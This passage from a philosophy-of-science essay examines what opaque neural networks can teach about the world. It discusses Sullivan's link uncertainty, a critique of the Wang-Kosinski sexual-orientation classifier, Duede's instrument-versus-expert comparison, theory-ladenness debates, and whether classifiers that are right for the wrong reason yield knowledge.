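Sullivan then compares three neural networks. One distinguishes melanomas from harmless moles, and its link is strong because doctors already have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance indicates cancer. Another, Deep Patient, learned from the records of over 700,000 hospital patients and predicted 78 medical problems. Its developers suspected that it had unexpected trouble with uncomplicated diabetes because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so the frequency of testing did not set these patients apart. Sullivan infers that the model partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests, which leaves its link to the causes of disease uncertain. The link is weakest for the third network, which classifies people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. Sullivan considers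 the three networks equally opaque, but they differ in how much they help people understand, so she concludes that opacity cannot explain the difference.

The comparison shows that opacity is not the only limit, but the melanoma case is less secure than Sullivan suggests. The medical evidence is about moles. It doesn't establish that a particular network looks at the mole, and networks trained on such photographs have relied on rulers and ink markings. The link therefore needs evidence that the feature is connected with the disease and that the model uses that feature. Sullivan partly allows for this, saying that people need some high-level knowledge of how a model works and that heatmaps can expose a classifier that relies on a snowy background. But heatmaps are much better at exposing reliance on snow than reliance on cues that nobody suspects.

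### Faces from a dating site

The network that classified sexual orientation comes from a 2018 study by Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski. They used photographs of white American men and women from dating websites, where users had stated their orientation. According to Sullivan, the network received five pictures of each person. Given pictures of one gay and one straight person, it identified which was which 91% of the time for men and 83% for women.

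These figures are AUROCs, not shares of people classified correctly, so they don't show how often the network's labels would be right in a given population. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 men are gay, that the scores of both groups follow bell curves of the same width, and that the cut-off lies halfway between the two averages. With an AUROC of 0.91, the network would label about 41 of the gay men and 163 of the straight men as gay, so about four out of five of the men it labelled gay would be straight.

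Wang and Kosinski wanted to know whether facial features alone reveal sexual orientation. They also presented their result as support for a theory that same-gender orientation comes from unusual exposure to certain hormones before birth. The theory predicts that gay men and lesbians will have faces less typical of their gender. They argued that methods like theirs could help explain the origins of psychological traits.

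The main criticism is that a dating photograph shows much more than the shape of a face. People choose how to groom themselves and which picture to post, and gay and straight users may follow different conventions. Sullivan points out that such habits are unconnected to hormones in the womb. The researchers acknowledged that many of the features their network used were cultural, but still took the result as evidence for the hormone theory. Sullivan also objects that the study treats orientation as fixed and binary, and assumes that people who are openly gay online represent all gay people. She cites other research that counts against the hormone theory.

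The photographs therefore leave open whether the score came mostly from grooming or also from the bones of the face. If it came mostly from grooming, the study has shown that people's self-presentation carries information about their stated orientation, which is much less surprising. Showing that the bones of the face also contribute would take other pictures, with the same pose, lighting and expression for everyone and as little sign of grooming as possible. Even a high score on those would not identify hormones as the cause. Other critics, including Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West, published objections online. In Sullivan's view, these suggest that the study does not even show that orientation could be read from facial features.

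Sullivan adds in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* that the harm a mistake could do should affect how much evidence people demand. She sets a higher standard for this model than for the one that detects melanoma, because people used earlier theories about reading character from faces to justify racism and eugenics, and because gay people face discrimination across the world. One could object that harm is a reason to avoid using a model rather than to doubt its finding. The criticism about grooming doesn't depend on this dispute, because the photographs would fail to separate face from grooming even if the subject were harmless.

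### Does opacity matter in itself?

In the same later paper, Sullivan gives opacity a larger role. She distinguishes the external problem of lacking evidence that links a model to its target from the internal problem of establishing which dependencies the model contains. For example, a statement such as "if the border of this mole had been regular, the network would have called it harmless" has to be true of the network before anyone can check whether it is true of cancer. Scientists build such dependencies into a conventional model, but they have to extract them from a neural network after training, and the extraction method may be wrong. She thinks the internal problem requires more transparency when an error could do more harm.

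Others think opacity matters more generally. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, accepts that it is harmless when scientists can check an output independently, as when a network suggests a hypothesis for them to test. But if they treat the output itself as a finding, he argues, a good test record is not enough, because networks with equally good records can behave differently in use. Rare events also make up a large part of many real datasets, and a test set contains only some of them. Without access to the rules a network has learned, scientists can't tell where it will stop working.

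Florian Boge has a different objection, which Andrews (2025) discusses in *The Immortal Science of ML*. Boge argues that conventional modelling begins with concepts of the thing under study, whereas deep learning begins with concepts of the data, so the resulting model is conceptually too poor to help us understand mechanisms. On this view, more outside evidence would not be enough, because the network contains nothing that corresponds to a wolf's ancestry or a tumour's growth.

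Grote and colleagues summarise Maya Krishnan's view that models can often be justified without transparency, but that scientific discovery is an exception. They are not persuaded by the exception. They argue that if a network prompts a fruitful hypothesis, it does not matter whether the hypothesis describes how the network works, since scientists will have to test it by other means anyway. They also note that explanation methods can be wrong, disagree with one another and be deliberately manipulated, so anyone who relies on them must establish the reliability of a second model as well.

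This reply works for hypotheses that scientists go on to test, but not for a clinic that acts on each prediction. Besides trusting a score or reading the network's internal rules, the clinic can test the classifier from the outside, for example by swapping image backgrounds. Such a test only checks for a cue that someone suspects, so opacity is still a problem because the classifier may rely on others.

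### An instrument or an expert?

Duede asks what kind of trust a successful model deserves, and he compares models with two things scientists already rely on. The first is instruments. A Geiger counter works because radiation sets off an electrical charge in its tube, but people can rely on the device without understanding it. Seventeenth-century astronomers trusted telescopes although they could not fully explain how lenses bend light. They had good reason to think that a physical process connected the image with the sky, and they had tested the conditions in which telescopes worked.

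According to Duede, a neural network runs on a physical device, but its output depends on a learned mathematical function rather than a physical process, such as the expansion of heated mercury in a thermometer. That process is the same in every country, so a thermometer tested in one should work in another. Tests of a network are a much weaker guide, because a network that recognizes wolves by the snow around them can fail where wolves don't stand on snow. Computer simulations also depend on mathematical procedures, but scientists trust them because they know which principles the procedures apply and under what conditions those principles hold, which nobody knows for the rules inside a deep network.

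The other comparison is with experts. A physicist may accept a theorem because a respected mathematician proved it and other mathematicians reviewed the proof. Her trust is sound because someone has examined the proof. If a network has reasons for its outputs, nobody can examine them in this way. Heatmaps don't supply them, since they only estimate how the output would change if the input changed. Duede concludes that trust in deep learning can be justified, but on grounds that philosophers have yet to work out. He suggests that these may come from experimenting on the models. Grote and colleagues remark that he does not explain what the new kind of reliability would consist of.

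Grote and colleagues discuss a more practical proposal called *computational reliabilism*, in which a model is judged by whether it belongs to a process that produces correct results. The process should have four safeguards: formal checks and benchmark tests, tests under varied conditions, a history of successful use, and the judgement of experts in the field. They point out that the last two depend on the field having settled standards for using models, which the arrival of a model often unsettles. Courts, for instance, still disagree about how much weight a judge should give to a computer's estimate of risk. A history of success is also weak evidence if it comes from a narrow range of conditions, since the snow rule would have an excellent record after ten winters in one park.

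Reliable predictions do not guarantee good decisions, because people combine them with what they already know. A ranger who sees an animal on snow might put the odds at 19 to 1 in favour of a wolf. If she then treats the snow rule's prediction as independent evidence of the same strength, she will get odds of 361 to 1, although she has learned nothing new. A pathologist could make the same mistake with a model that mostly recognises a tumour's grade. To avoid it, she would need to know what the model responds to as well as how often it is right.

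### Who has to judge the dataset?

Andrews argues that learning from data alone, without any theory of the subject, is impossible to achieve and harmful to pursue. Some scientists and journalists have claimed that machine learning does this, and Andrews calls the idea the *theory-free ideal*. People can generalise from past cases only if they have already decided what counts as another case of the same kind. The no-free-lunch theorems support this point by showing that all learning methods do equally well when averaged over every possible pattern the world might follow. A method can therefore succeed only if its assumptions suit the world it is used in. Andrews finds such assumptions in the choice of problem, the collection of data, the design of the model and the measure of success.

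Andrews illustrates this with a success and a failure. The success is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Its developers gave it information about how related proteins had evolved and wrote measures of error that reflected the geometry of chemical bonds. The failure is a common method for studying gene activity in single cells, which reduces data with thousands of dimensions to a two-dimensional map. Its users praise it as free from human preconceptions. When Tara Chari and Lior Pachter applied part of the procedure to a shape they already knew, the map did not reveal the shape and showed groups that did not exist. Two chosen cases cannot establish that theory generally makes the difference between success and failure, but the second shows that a method can impose structure on data while its users believe they are only looking at the data.

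In *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, Termine, Ratti and Facchini argue that building a model is mostly *theory-indifferent*, meaning that nobody needs to know the subject to do it. They contrast neural networks with the standard model of an epidemic, whose equations come from ideas about how people catch a disease and recover. A neural network's weights come from an automatic search for the smallest error, and engineers can choose its design by the format of the data. An engineer could take a network that detects signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans and retrain it to detect arthritis in knee scans without learning anything about knees. AlphaFold's developers used theory, but Termine and colleagues hold that accurate models do not generally require it.

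Termine and colleagues accept that theory still gets into the model through the data, which they call *theory-infection*. Biologists decide what a database records and what to call it, and a model trained on the database inherits those decisions. Termine and colleagues regard this as separate from model-building because the people who prepare a dataset are rarely the ones who train the model. They also agree that scientists need theory to use a model.

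The two sides disagree less about what happens than about where model-building begins. Termine and colleagues define good performance as accuracy on data from the same distribution as the training data, and within that limit they seem to be right. Someone who has never heard of wolves could build a classifier that scores 95% on the selected photographs. But that score supports only the claim about that collection of photographs. The experiments with different loss functions showed that theory-indifferent choices can still affect which cue a model learns, and an engineer who knows nothing about wolves cannot tell which result is better.

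If Andrews is right, someone who knows the subject has to take part from the start, because deciding what to photograph and what to count as success requires that knowledge. If Termine and colleagues are right, the engineer can leave the subject to others, but then the people who assemble the data and the people who use the model have to judge whether the data are suitable. The risk is that nobody will make that judgement. The engineer who retrains the network on knee scans may not know that the patients with arthritis came from a different clinic, and the clinic may not realise that this matters.

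Deciding what the labels mean sometimes requires knowledge of the subject. Sullivan describes a study of racial bias in American police stops that used records of each driver's race as the officer perceived it. The researchers thought this could introduce errors and suggested asking the drivers their race or having a third person judge it from their licence photograph. These methods may give different answers about whether the police are biased, and no test score can determine which one measures the right thing.

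### Right for the wrong reason

Philosophers generally hold that a belief can be true and well supported without being knowledge, because it may be true by luck. Grote and colleagues describe two attempts to apply this idea to machine learning. In one, Jonathan Vandenburgh argues that a model produces knowledge only if it registers the right features and would still be accurate if circumstances were different. The snow rule fails this test even when it correctly labels a wolf on snow, because it would have labeled the same wolf a husky if it had been standing on grass.

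Stefan Buijsman sets a weaker requirement. A process has to be reliable only in circumstances similar to the actual ones, provided the range is wide enough that the connection between input and output is not accidental. In a park where wolves keep to the snowy hills all winter and huskies to the cleared village streets, the snow rule might meet this requirement, depending on which circumstances count as similar. If they include a wolf crossing a cleared road a hundred metres away, the rule fails this requirement too.

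What can be known from a result also depends on what the user already knows. Two rangers in this park might get the same correct answer. One knows that the classifier only detects snow and that huskies never leave the village. She has good grounds for believing that the animal is a wolf, and she will stop relying on the classifier if huskies start to leave the village. The other thinks that the classifier recognises wolves by their bodies, so he has no idea when to stop trusting it. It seems fair to say that the first ranger knows the animal is a wolf and to doubt that the second does. A user can therefore sometimes know that a label is correct even when the classifier relies on the wrong cue, but cannot use the result as evidence about wolves' bodies.

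Knowing that a model's label is correct may also be of very little use. A model that recognises collapsed lungs by the chest drains used to treat them can be right about these patients, and its users may know exactly how it works, but the patients' doctors already know the diagnosis.
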